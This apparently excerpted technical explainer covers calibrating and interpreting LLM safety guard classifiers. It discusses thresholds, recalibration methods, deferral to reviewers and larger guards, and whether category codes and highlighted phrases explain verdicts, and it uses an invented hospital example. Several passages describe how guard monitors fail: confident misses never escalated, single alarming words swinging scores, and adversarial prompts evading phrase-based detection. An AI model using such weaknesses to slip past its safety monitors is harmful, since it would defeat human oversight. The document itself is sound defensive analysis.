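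"Unsafe" is still the more likely label at 0.731, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict as before. But a screen that blocks at 0.9 would have blocked this prompt at its original score of 0.953 and now lets it through. To keep blocking the same prompts, the operator has to convert the threshold too, from 0.9 to 0.675. At the hospital, T = 3 would lower the nurse's score from 0.93 to 0.70, so her question would fall below the old threshold of 0.80 and be let through. Leaving the threshold at 0.80 has the same effect as raising it to 0.985 on the old scale, so every harmful prompt with an original score below 0.985 would also get through.

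Platt scaling multiplies the gap by one fitted number and adds another. The added number shifts all scores in the same direction, which temperature scaling can't do, so it can change verdicts even at a threshold of 0.5. It can also correct for a change in prevalence. Moving from balanced data to a prevalence of 1% means subtracting 4.6 from every gap, and if the labelled prompts came from the hospital's own traffic, fitting Platt scaling would include that shift without a separate correction. A temperature fitted on the same prompts could only make all the scores less extreme.

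Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a particular formula. Suppose the hospital labels 20 prompts at each of four scores and finds that, from the lowest score to the highest, 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% are harmful. The drop from 50% to 40% violates the assumption, so the method pools those two groups and gives both 45%. This flexibility requires more data. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains about 10 harmful ones, so the top steps of the curve would depend on a few cases.

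Contextual calibration needs no labelled prompts. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. The operator then divides each label's probability on a real prompt by its probability on the blank one, and scales the results to add up to 1. The correction is large for WildGuard, which gave "safe" a probability of 99.5% on a blank prompt. A prompt with an original risk score of 0.05 gets a new score of 0.91, and a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores flags every prompt whose original score was above 0.005 as "unsafe".

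Batch calibration does the same with the guard's average answer over a batch of real prompts. It works poorly when one label really is much more common than the other. If the hospital's guard were perfectly calibrated at a prevalence of 1%, its average risk score would be 0.01, and the method would raise every score above 0.01 to more than 0.5.

| Method | What the operator fits or measures | Data needed |
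|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Labelled prompts |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Labelled prompts in realistic proportions |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step curve | Many more labelled prompts |
| Contextual calibration | The guard's answer to a blank input | None, but the operator must be able to run the guard on a blank input |
| Batch calibration | The guard's average answer | Unlabelled prompts from the traffic in question |

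An operator who receives only a score from a vendor can still fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to it, but no method can turn a true-or-false output into a graded probability.

### How much rescaling helps

In Hu's tests of general-purpose models, temperature scaling worked very well. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random splits.

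| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but OLMo's high miss rate and Llama's high false-alarm rate did not change, because the verdicts stayed the same.

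Liu and colleagues had much less success with guard models. They didn't have a separate labelled set for each benchmark, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other benchmarks. The table gives the average ECE, in percent, on prompts over the same seven benchmarks as before.

| Guard | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
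| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Even the small gains from temperature scaling are partly an artefact, because the averages include XSTest itself. For the original Llama Guard, XSTest accounts for almost three quarters of the improvement.

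Hu and Liu and colleagues tested different kinds of model on different data, so the contrast between their results doesn't show that guards are harder to recalibrate. One of Liu and colleagues' experiments suggests that the data used to fit the temperature matter a lot. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 28.6% before recalibration, 26.0% with the temperature fitted on XSTest, and 19.9% with a temperature fitted on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training set. The corresponding figures for Llama Guard 3 were 20.5%, 20.4% and 16.4%.

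An ECE of 16% to 20% is still poor, possibly in part because Liu and colleagues only searched temperatures up to 5. Five of Hu's six models needed higher temperatures. The guards may not have, but if they did, the search could not have found the right values.

Other evidence suggests that guards can be recalibrated well. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 18 guards from four families, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on ten benchmarks. The guards' original ECEs ranged from 6% to 28%, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought them below 2.5% in most cases. For the hospital, I think having a few hundred labelled prompts from its own staff matters more than which of these three methods it uses.

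Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts when there are no labelled data, because it lowered the average ECE of every guard except WildGuard. That recommendation looks weak without the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts. On the five mixed benchmarks, contextual calibration lowered average ECE only for the original Llama Guard (19.7% to 17.8%) and Aegis-Guard-Defensive (19.7% to 15.2%). It raised the average for the other four guards, with WildGuard's rising from 18.1% to 33.7%.

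This is because most of these guards lean towards "safe" on a blank prompt, so the correction raises their risk scores, which is bound to look good on a benchmark where every prompt is harmful. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.1% on HarmBench's plain prompts but rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where most prompts are harmless. The results on jailbreak prompts fit this explanation. There, contextual calibration cut Llama Guard 2's ECE from 59.6% to 35.0%. It raised the ECE of Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which leans towards "unsafe" on a blank prompt, from 40.4% to 54.5%. A hospital where nearly every prompt is harmless should expect results closer to those on the moderation benchmark.

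### Setting a threshold from costs

With calibrated scores, an operator can derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Passing a prompt with risk p costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a miss. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09. The hospital's threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if blocking a harmless question is four times as bad as passing a harmful one. That could be right for clinical staff who need dosing information quickly, but probably few operators who choose 0.80 have worked out that it implies this ratio.

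The relative seriousness of misses and false alarms also affects which model to use. Hu calculates each model's average loss per prompt from its false alarms and misses, weighted by prevalence and by how serious each error is. OLMo has the lowest loss of the models when harmful prompts are rare and the two errors are equally serious. At a prevalence of 5%, counting each error as 1, its loss is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, but passing every prompt would give a loss of only 0.05. If a miss counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the loss is 0.50 for passing every prompt, 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. When harmful prompts are rare, a screen is worth having only if misses are much more serious than false alarms, or if its false-alarm rate is very low.

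### Calibrating to a false-alarm rate

Security companies often avoid probabilities because the chance that a flagged prompt is an attack depends on how common attacks are and what they look like, and both change quickly. Cisco instead calibrates its detectors to the false-alarm rate, which depends only on harmless traffic. That traffic is plentiful and changes more slowly.

Berlin (2026) describes the method in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. The developer runs the detector on a large set of harmless inputs and sorts the scores. The share of these inputs that score at or above a given threshold estimates the false-alarm rate at that threshold. A fixed table then converts that rate into the score customers see. The last column shows how many harmless inputs the developer needs to estimate each rate to within about 50% of its value.

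| Customer's score | Harmless inputs that score this high | Harmless inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 10 | 160 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 100 | 1,600 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.70 | 1 in 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.85 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 million |

When Cisco retrains a detector, it refits the conversion, so a customer who blocks at 0.50 should still block about one harmless request in 1,000. This would avoid the problem Perspective users had when an update halved the number of prompts flagged at the same threshold.

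A score of 0.50 on this scale doesn't mean a 50% chance of harm, because that chance still depends on how common harmful prompts are. The hospital can use the score to work out how many of its nurses' questions it will block, but not how many of the blocked prompts are dangerous.

The harmless sample also has to be free of harmful prompts. Suppose the hospital uses 100,000 unlabelled prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% by setting the threshold so that 100 prompts exceed it. If 90 of those are harmful, only 10 harmless prompts exceed the threshold, and the real false-alarm rate is about 0.01%. The screen would then miss harmful prompts that it could have caught without exceeding the intended rate. People can prevent this with fairly little work by labelling just the highest-scoring prompts.

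Berlin's public validation uses credit-card transactions, not prompts. The calibration used 59,706 legitimate transactions, and the test used 139,315 others. A target false-alarm rate of 1% gave an actual rate of 1.02%, and a target of 0.1% gave 0.1005%. At a target of 0.01%, the detector flagged 13 transactions, a rate of 0.0093%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from 0.005% to 0.016%.

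Both groups came from the same dataset, so this is good evidence that the method works when new harmless data resemble the old. It doesn't show how much the rates shift when users change their behaviour, and Berlin names such drift as a limitation.

The drift can be large for prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. The thresholds are imprecise because they came from only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance alone would rarely raise the share flagged from 5% to more than about 8%.

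Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate closer to its target. It also revealed that the detectors, despite their high AUC, missed most jailbreaks of some types at that threshold. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones at which a screen would block too many harmless prompts to be usable.

An update to the underlying model can also change the false-alarm rate of such a detector. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes a check that needs no new labels. The operator rescores the harmless prompts from the original calibration after the update and compares the mean and standard deviation of the scores with the old values. For example, if the original scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and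 the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold will flag about 6%. This estimate assumes a bell curve, so it would probably work badly on probabilities that bunch near 0 and 1.

### Reasoning guards at a strict false-alarm rate

Bunched scores cause a more serious problem when an operator sets a strict limit on false alarms. In Berlin's card data, 24 legitimate transactions shared the highest score, so the detector could flag either all 24 or none of them. Reasoning guards have the same problem, which lowers their recall.

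*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard with 1 billion parameters, to LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder trained on the same examples without the reasoning. Their average F1 scores are nearly the same, at 82.1% for GuardReasoner and 82.9% for LeanGuard. But when Na set the thresholds to allow a 1% false-alarm rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%.

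Recalibration can't close this gap because recall at a given false-alarm rate depends only on how the guard ranks the items, and a formula that preserves their order doesn't change that recall. Rounding the scores in a log makes the problem worse by creating more ties. Logging the logits avoids those extra ties but doesn't improve the guard's original ranking.

Na's two guards differ in architecture as well as in reasoning. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Reasoning's Razor* that the reasoning itself is responsible. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data to answer with and without reasoning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, recall averaged 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. They also tracked a model's risk score for a harmless prompt, which rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning, before the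 model gave the wrong verdict.

The figures are rough because the Aegis test set has only 126 harmless prompts. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows just one, and a single badly scored prompt can sharply lower the recall. But the pattern appears in several kinds of model, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports something similar for images and text. In that paper, rescaling with a single temperature cut the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%, while the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

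Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, stated scores gave zero recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on several datasets. Combining the scores from the two modes worked better, keeping most of the accuracy from reasoning and the better recall from answering directly. An operator would have to run the guard twice to combine them, though the direct answer takes little compute compared with the reasoning.

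### Sending uncertain prompts to people

A screen can act on its high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to a reviewer, but this works only if its errors are concentrated among the low-confidence verdicts. Hu tested this by removing each model's least confident items and measuring the error rate on the rest. The last column, calculated from Hu's figures, is the share of all errors that reviewers would see if they took the least confident half of the items. Choosing items at random would give 50%.

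| Model | Error rate, no review | After reviewing a fifth | After reviewing half | Errors that reach reviewers (half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

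Reviewing half of the items cut Gemma's error rate on the other half from 17.3% to 8.4%. Most services can't review half of all prompts, though, and reviewing a fifth leaves Gemma's error rate at 12.6%. OLMo benefits least, even though it has one of the lowest ECEs. About 38% of its errors are in the more confident half of its verdicts, which reviewers wouldn't see.

Temperature scaling can't help here, because it never changes which of two verdicts is more confident. Suppose the hospital's guard wrongly blocks the nurse at 0.93 and correctly blocks someone else at 0.85. With T = 3, the scores become 0.70 and 0.64. A reviewer with time for only the least confident verdict should check the nurse's case, but will pick the other one both before and after scaling. Temperature scaling uses only the gap between the logits, which doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

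Recalibration does change which cases a fixed rule sends to review. If the hospital reviews every verdict with confidence below 0.9, the nurse's case is reviewed only after scaling. Every other prompt with an original confidence below 0.9986 is then reviewed too, so the reviewers may get far more cases than they can handle, even though the rule is no better at finding errors.

Platt scaling is a partial exception. The constant it adds preserves the order of the risk scores but moves the point where "safe" turns into "unsafe", which changes which verdicts count as uncertain. This could help with a guard that leans heavily towards one label, though it still can't separate two prompts with the same score.

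*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies when a simple model can safely replace an expensive one. It similarly finds that the share of cases the simple model can take over depends mainly on how well the scores rank the cases, and much less on calibration.

### Sending uncertain prompts to larger guards

A larger guard can replace the reviewer. In the study of 18 guards, a guard with 2 billion parameters checked every prompt and passed the uncertain ones to a guard with 8 billion. Accuracy was within one percentage point of the larger guard's alone, and the cost was 55% lower. If cost is proportional to size, the larger guard must have checked about one prompt in five.

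This saves money but leaves some errors uncorrected. The larger guard never receives the prompts that the small guard gets wrong with high confidence, and it may repeat the small guard's mistakes on the prompts it does receive. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) therefore trains a separate router to recognise prompts that are hard for the small guard, instead of relying on that guard's own confidence.

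*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the successor to the Anthropic system mentioned earlier, checks all traffic with classifiers that need little compute and sends exchanges that look suspicious to one that needs more. It escalates these exchanges whether or not the first stage is uncertain, so the second classifier would recheck even a confident false alarm like the nurse's. It would never see an attack that the first stage confidently missed, so the first threshold has to be low enough to let very few attacks through.

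Pham and colleagues show that a deferral rule can transfer badly to new data. They chose a confidence threshold at which their guard would handle at least 80% of development examples automatically, and applied it to three other test sets. The version trained with a penalty for overconfidence handled about three quarters of those examples, close to the target, while the version trained without it handled only about two fifths and deferred the rest. Its accuracy on the examples it handled could still look good, because those were the easy ones.

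### Predicting errors from more than one signal

To find confident errors, an operator needs information that the score doesn't contain. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct. The simpler model uses the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and two special answers it can give, one for missing evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't cover. These answers can also guide the follow-up, since a gap in the policy is better addressed by a rule change than by another reviewer.

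On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, this made it much easier to separate GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. The AUC rose from 83.6% with the best single signal to 93.5%, and the number of cases sent to reviewers fell from 331 to 148. For GPT-4o, the AUC rose only from 90.5% to 90.6%. Results on a set of videos in 12 languages were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the AUC fell from 75% to 68%. The method also needs labelled training data, about 3,500 examples for the text benchmark. A hospital that labelled that many prompts could also use them to recalibrate or retrain its guard.

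Bachar and colleagues also report large savings, with the cost for GPT-4o mini falling from $132 to $38, but these figures are hard to accept as actual spending. Their formula adds a cost for every error that gets through and subtracts the same amount for every error a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. Trusting every verdict results in 150 errors and costs $127, or about $0.85 per error. They set the cost of a review at roughly 64% of that, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80, more than double the reported $38. The drop in the number of reviews is better evidence that the method helps, at least for GPT-4o mini on text.

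## Category codes and highlighted phrases as explanations

Recalibration can correct the 0.93 score for the nurse's prompt, but the hospital can't use it to find out what produced the score. The log entry has two fields that seem to explain it: the category code "self-harm/instructions" and the highlighted phrases "single dose" and "overdose". But the guard may not have used the code or the phrases to reach its verdict.

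### The verdict comes before the code

A guard like Llama Guard writes a category code only after it has written "unsafe", so the probability of each code depends on that word as well as on the prompt.

A reader should multiply the score by the code's probability to get the guard's probability for a category. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.93 and, after writing that word, gives self-harm 0.60, regulated substances 0.25 and everything else 0.15. Its probability for "unsafe" and self-harm together is 0.93 × 0.60, or about 0.56, but the log shows 0.93 next to a self-harm code, which looks like 93% confidence in self-harm. The code probabilities also add up to 1 for any prompt, so if an operator forced the word "unsafe" after a request for a soup recipe, the guard would still output a category code.

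A guard reads the whole list of categories before it gives a verdict, so a category's definition can influence that verdict. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) compared guards with and without nine extra fine-grained categories. Adding them raised the average F1 on safe/unsafe verdicts from 78.7% to 80.3% over four tests, although F1 fell from 78.9% to 75.9% on OpenAI's moderation prompts. The category code in the guard's output doesn't, by itself, show whether the definition influenced a particular verdict.

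*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose first output token is the risk category. The guard blocks a prompt only if that token's probability reaches the threshold the operator has set for the category. A score of 0.93 next to a self-harm code would then be the guard's confidence in self-harm specifically. But overlapping categories can split the probability. If self-harm and regulated substances each get 0.45 and both thresholds are 0.5, the prompt passes even though their combined probability is 0.90.

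*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses an encoder that scores the verdict and the categories separately. Each category has its own probability and is reported if that probability exceeds a threshold. The scoring formulas do not require the verdict and categories to agree, so a prompt could be labelled "unsafe" with no category, or "safe" with one.

Developers can easily overlook such differences. In Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, the wrapper for Llama Guard 3 copies the model's raw output, such as "unsafe" and a category code, into a field called "explanation".

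### What a code can hide

A guard can only assign categories from its own list. *R-Judge* (2024), a benchmark of safety judgements about AI agents, lists the six categories of the original Llama Guard: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. None of them covers medical advice. If this guard wrongly flagged the nurse's question, it would probably assign self-harm or regulated substances as the nearest fit. Llama Guard 2 has 11 categories, including "Specialized Advice", and might assign that one instead. After an upgrade, the hospital's dashboard could show fewer self-harm cases even if the same words were triggering the same blocks.

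Several categories can also fit the same prompt. In the Aegis2.0 taxonomy, someone who considered the nurse's question unsafe could file it under "Suicide and Self Harm", "Controlled/Regulated substances" or "Unauthorized Advice". The dataset's annotators could assign more than one category, choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words, or choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases. A guard that must return a code from a fixed list of harms has no equivalent of "Needs Caution", so it can give a borderline prompt the same code as a blatant one.

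Counts of category codes can also mislead, because a guard outputs a code only when it detects something. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on policies from real platforms. On Instagram's policies, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for detecting hate speech but 0.273 for detecting identity misrepresentation. These scores don't measure whether the guards assigned the right code, but an operator who counts codes from such guards will probably undercount identity misrepresentation much more than hate speech.

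### How often guards name the right category

Liu and colleagues tested only safe/unsafe verdicts because the guards and datasets used different taxonomies. *ThinkGuard* (2025) had a similar difficulty with WildGuard, which names no category. The few researchers who measure category accuracy get very different results, partly because they differ on what counts as correct.

Ghosh and colleagues report a score of 92% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. They grouped overlapping categories into broader themes, which is sensible because a profane message can also be hateful, and counted a code as correct if it fell within the same theme as the true label. The score therefore shows only that the guard usually identifies the right theme, so an operator who wants to know which rule to revise needs a stricter test.

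Stepanov and Smechov compared their largest model with GLiGuard on both tasks. The table gives macro-F1 for the verdict and accuracy for the category, in percent.

| Prompts | Opir, verdict | Opir, category | GLiGuard, verdict | GLiGuard, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 93.1 | 62.8 | 81.6 | 24.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 97.9 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 39.1 |
| PolyGuard | 81.2 | 48.0 | 82.9 | 34.2 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 89.3 | 41.8 | 66.7 | 20.4 |

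Both models were much worse at naming the category than at reaching the verdict. Some of the gap is inevitable because choosing among many labels is harder than choosing between two, and because the metrics differ. Opir also had an advantage on the top two rows because its training data included parts of Aegis2.0 and WildGuardMix. Even so, GLiGuard's verdicts on PolyGuard were slightly better than Opir's but its categories were considerably worse, so verdict accuracy is a poor guide to category accuracy. The comparison leaves out generative guards, so it doesn't show how accurate Llama Guard's codes are.

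People also find categories difficult. *HINTBench* (2026) tests how well models and people find risky steps in records of AI agents' actions, and scores them with and without requiring them to name the type of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 falls from 58% to 36% when the type must match, and people's falls from 90% to 73%. Agent records are longer and more complicated than prompts, but the human result suggests that some errors come from unclear boundaries between categories.

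An operator who measures category accuracy should leave out prompts that both the guard and human labelers mark as safe. If 1% of prompts are unsafe, almost every prompt correctly gets no code, so a guard could score above 95% on all traffic while getting most of its codes wrong. The "risk consistency" measure in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) covers only cases where the reference label or the prediction indicates a risk.

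### Two tests of what moves the verdict

Liu and colleagues ran two small experiments relevant to what guards actually base their verdicts on. In the first, they compared each guard's scores for a blank prompt (a single space) and for the single word "unsafe". Neither prompt asks for anything harmful. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much the word multiplied the odds of an "unsafe" verdict.

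| Guard | Probability of "safe" for a space | For the word "unsafe" | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% | 14 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 18 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% | 4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% | 6 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 17 |

One word changed the verdict for only two of the six guards, Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Permissive, although Liu and colleagues conclude that one word can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe". Aegis-Guard-Defensive already called the blank prompt unsafe. The other guards are less robust than their verdicts suggest. WildGuard's odds moved more than Llama Guard's, and its verdict stayed the same only because it started so far on the safe side. The same shift would decide the verdict on a prompt whose score was already near the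 threshold.

However, the result doesn't transfer directly to the word "overdose" in the nurse's prompt. "Unsafe" is also a label the guard can output, so the guard may partly be repeating a word from the prompt. A one-word prompt is also very different from a real question, where the other words can outweigh an alarming one.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a space, and asked three guards to judge the response. A blank response can't violate a policy, so the correct answer is always "safe".

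| Guard | Average probability of "safe" after safe prompts | After unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The verdict on the response therefore partly reflected the prompt. Even safe prompts had an effect, since Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8% when the prompt was blank too. This may be because the guards were trained on few blank responses, and an unsafe prompt in the training data is probably a useful clue that the response is unsafe too. If the hospital also screened replies, a self-harm code logged against a reply could describe what the nurse typed.

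### How guards choose evidence phrases

Islam and Surdeanu's guard, LEG, has separate components for the verdict and the word labels, and neither uses the other's result. Both work from the encoder's output, which represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its context.

The word labels in the training data come from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it two leading questions about every prompt, one asking why it is considered safe and the other why it is considered unsafe. They kept the answers only if the model rejected the false premise and accepted the true one, and used only the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, this left "hack" and "steal personal data". The procedure produced labels for about two thirds of the prompts in Aegis2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat.

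LEG learns to mark the words that another model has labeled incriminating. On Aegis2.0, its largest version matched those labels with an F1 of 79.6%. LIME and SHAP, two established methods that repeatedly remove words from a prompt and record how a classifier's score changes, scored 31.7% and 45.9%. Islam and Surdeanu take these low scores as evidence that such methods are less effective.

The benchmark measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so it doesn't support that conclusion. LIME and SHAP at least query the classifier they explain. If they mark different words from GPT-4o-mini, they may be inaccurate, or the classifier may rely on words that don't look incriminating. In the second case, the method with the lower F1 would be more faithful.

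ARBITER, a later guard with 8 billion parameters, writes its phrases as text. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained it to write a case for "safe", a case for "unsafe" and a short comparison before its label. Two annotators judged that the comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of 200 examples. After the label, as Llama Guard does with its codes, ARBITER copies out the words or phrases that make the prompt unsafe. It learned these phrases from LEG's training data, so they also derive from GPT-4o-mini.

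Neither guard explains its misses this way. When ARBITER labels a prompt safe, its explanation is always the fixed text "safe prompt". LEG marks only words it classifies as unsafe, so a harmful prompt that it misses may have no marked words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers can test highlighted phrases by changing the prompt and running the guard again. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when they remove the phrases. Sufficiency is the guard's score for the phrases alone. Some papers instead report sufficiency as the gap between the full prompt's score and the score for the phrases alone, so lower is better. The scores below, like the nurse's question, are invented.

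| Text given to the guard | Risk score |
|---|---|
| The full question | 0.93 |
| Without "single dose" and "overdose" | 0.35 |
| Only "single dose" and "overdose" | 0.88 |
| Without "single dose" | 0.91 |
| Without "overdose" | 0.40 |
| Without "60 kg adult" and "blood levels" | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.93 − 0.35, or 0.58, so the verdict depended heavily on the two phrases. Sufficiency is 0.88, so the guard would have blocked the phrases on their own. These results suggest that the clinical wording had little effect on the guard's verdict.

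Testing the highlighted phrases as a group can hide one that has little effect on the score. Removing "single dose" lowers the score by only 0.02, while removing "overdose" lowers it by 0.53. If the log had highlighted only "single dose", the explanation would have looked reasonable but left out the phrase with the much larger effect.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. If the nurse had written "overdose" in one sentence and "toxic dose" in another, removing either might leave the score near 0.93 because the other was enough to produce it. The highlighted phrase would then have low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency. If removing the phrases instead caused a large drop, but the phrases alone received a low score, that would mean the original score depended on both the phrases and their context.

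### What the masking tests found

Islam and Surdeanu masked the one, two or three words that LEG most confidently marked as unsafe, then remeasured the F1 of its verdicts. Islam and colleagues deleted the phrases ARBITER highlighted and measured the average probability of "unsafe", which is comprehensiveness in the sense above. The table covers guards trained and tested on the same dataset, and its LEG results are for the largest version. Before deletion, ARBITER's average probability is about 1.00 in every row.

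| Dataset | LEG's F1, nothing masked | One word masked | Three words masked | ARBITER's score, one phrase deleted | All phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 | 87.8% | 66.1% | 37.8% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8% | 70.9% | 56.8% | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0% | 83.9% | 77.7% | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The verdicts depended heavily on the highlighted words on Aegis2.0, but less so on WildGuardMix. On Aegis2.0, masking one highlighted word lowered LEG's F1 by more than 20 points, and deleting all of ARBITER's phrases gave a comprehensiveness of 0.81. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered LEG's F1 by only about 10 points, and ARBITER's score still averaged 0.56 after all its phrases were deleted. Reasoning guards tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so ARBITER probably still flagged roughly half of the prompts with high confidence, which would mean that its verdicts on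 those prompts did not depend on the phrases alone.

WildGuardMix contains many adversarial prompts, which often surround a request with a long invented scenario, so removing a few words may leave plenty of other evidence of harm. The guards may also have learned to recognise the style of such prompts, which no short phrase would capture. The masking tests can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

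The evidence in both papers supports the claim that on some datasets the verdict often depends on the highlighted words. This is narrower than their conclusion that the explanations are faithful. ARBITER's test includes only harmful prompts that the guard correctly flagged, so it leaves out false alarms like the nurse's. LEG's test includes false alarms but reports only an overall F1, so readers can't tell how these errors affect the score.

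### Other reasons for a falling score

Masking produces text that people don't write. Without its two phrases, the nurse's question begins "What of paracetamol counts as an in a 60 kg adult". A guard's score for garbled text may reflect the guard's default more than the missing words. If a guard leans strongly towards "safe" on a blank prompt, as WildGuard does, removing almost anything could lower its score and make the removed words look important. Aegis-Guard-Defensive leans towards "unsafe", so its score might stay high even without the decisive word.

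Removing words can also change the correct label. Without the word "kill", "How to kill someone?" is no longer a harmful request, and a good guard should classify it as safe. LEG's test still counts that verdict as an error, because it uses the original labels. The drop in F1 shows that the verdict depended on the word, but not whether the guard reacted to the word itself or to the request it expressed. A guard that reacts to the word "overdose" will constantly block clinicians like the nurse, while one that reacts to requests for self-harm instructions will block them much less. To check which kind it has, the hospital could replace "overdose" with "toxic amount", which keeps the meaning, and see whether the score falls.

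A masking test therefore needs a comparison. Neither paper reports the effect of removing the same number of random words, and neither measures sufficiency. Both report that the effect grows as more words are removed, but that would probably also be true of random words. In the nurse's example, removing "60 kg adult" and "blood levels" lowers the score by 0.03, compared with 0.58 for the highlighted phrases. Without this comparison, the hospital couldn't tell how much of the 0.58 came from damaging the sentence.

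Removing random words is a weak comparison, since many of them will be words like "the" or "of". A harder comparison removes other words that look just as alarming, or words chosen by a model with no access to the guard. Suppose the hospital asks an unrelated chatbot to pick the incriminating words in each prompt, and removing them lowers the guard's score as much as removing the highlighted words does. The guard's highlights would then be accurate for those prompts, but only because the harmful words were obvious. They could easily fail on a prompt where the guard relied on something unexpected, which is when an operator most needs an explanation.

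Masking one random word is unlikely to lower a guard's F1 by 20 points, so the words LEG highlights on Aegis2.0 probably affect the guard's predictions. The 4-point drop on WildGuardMix is much harder to interpret without a comparison to masking random words.

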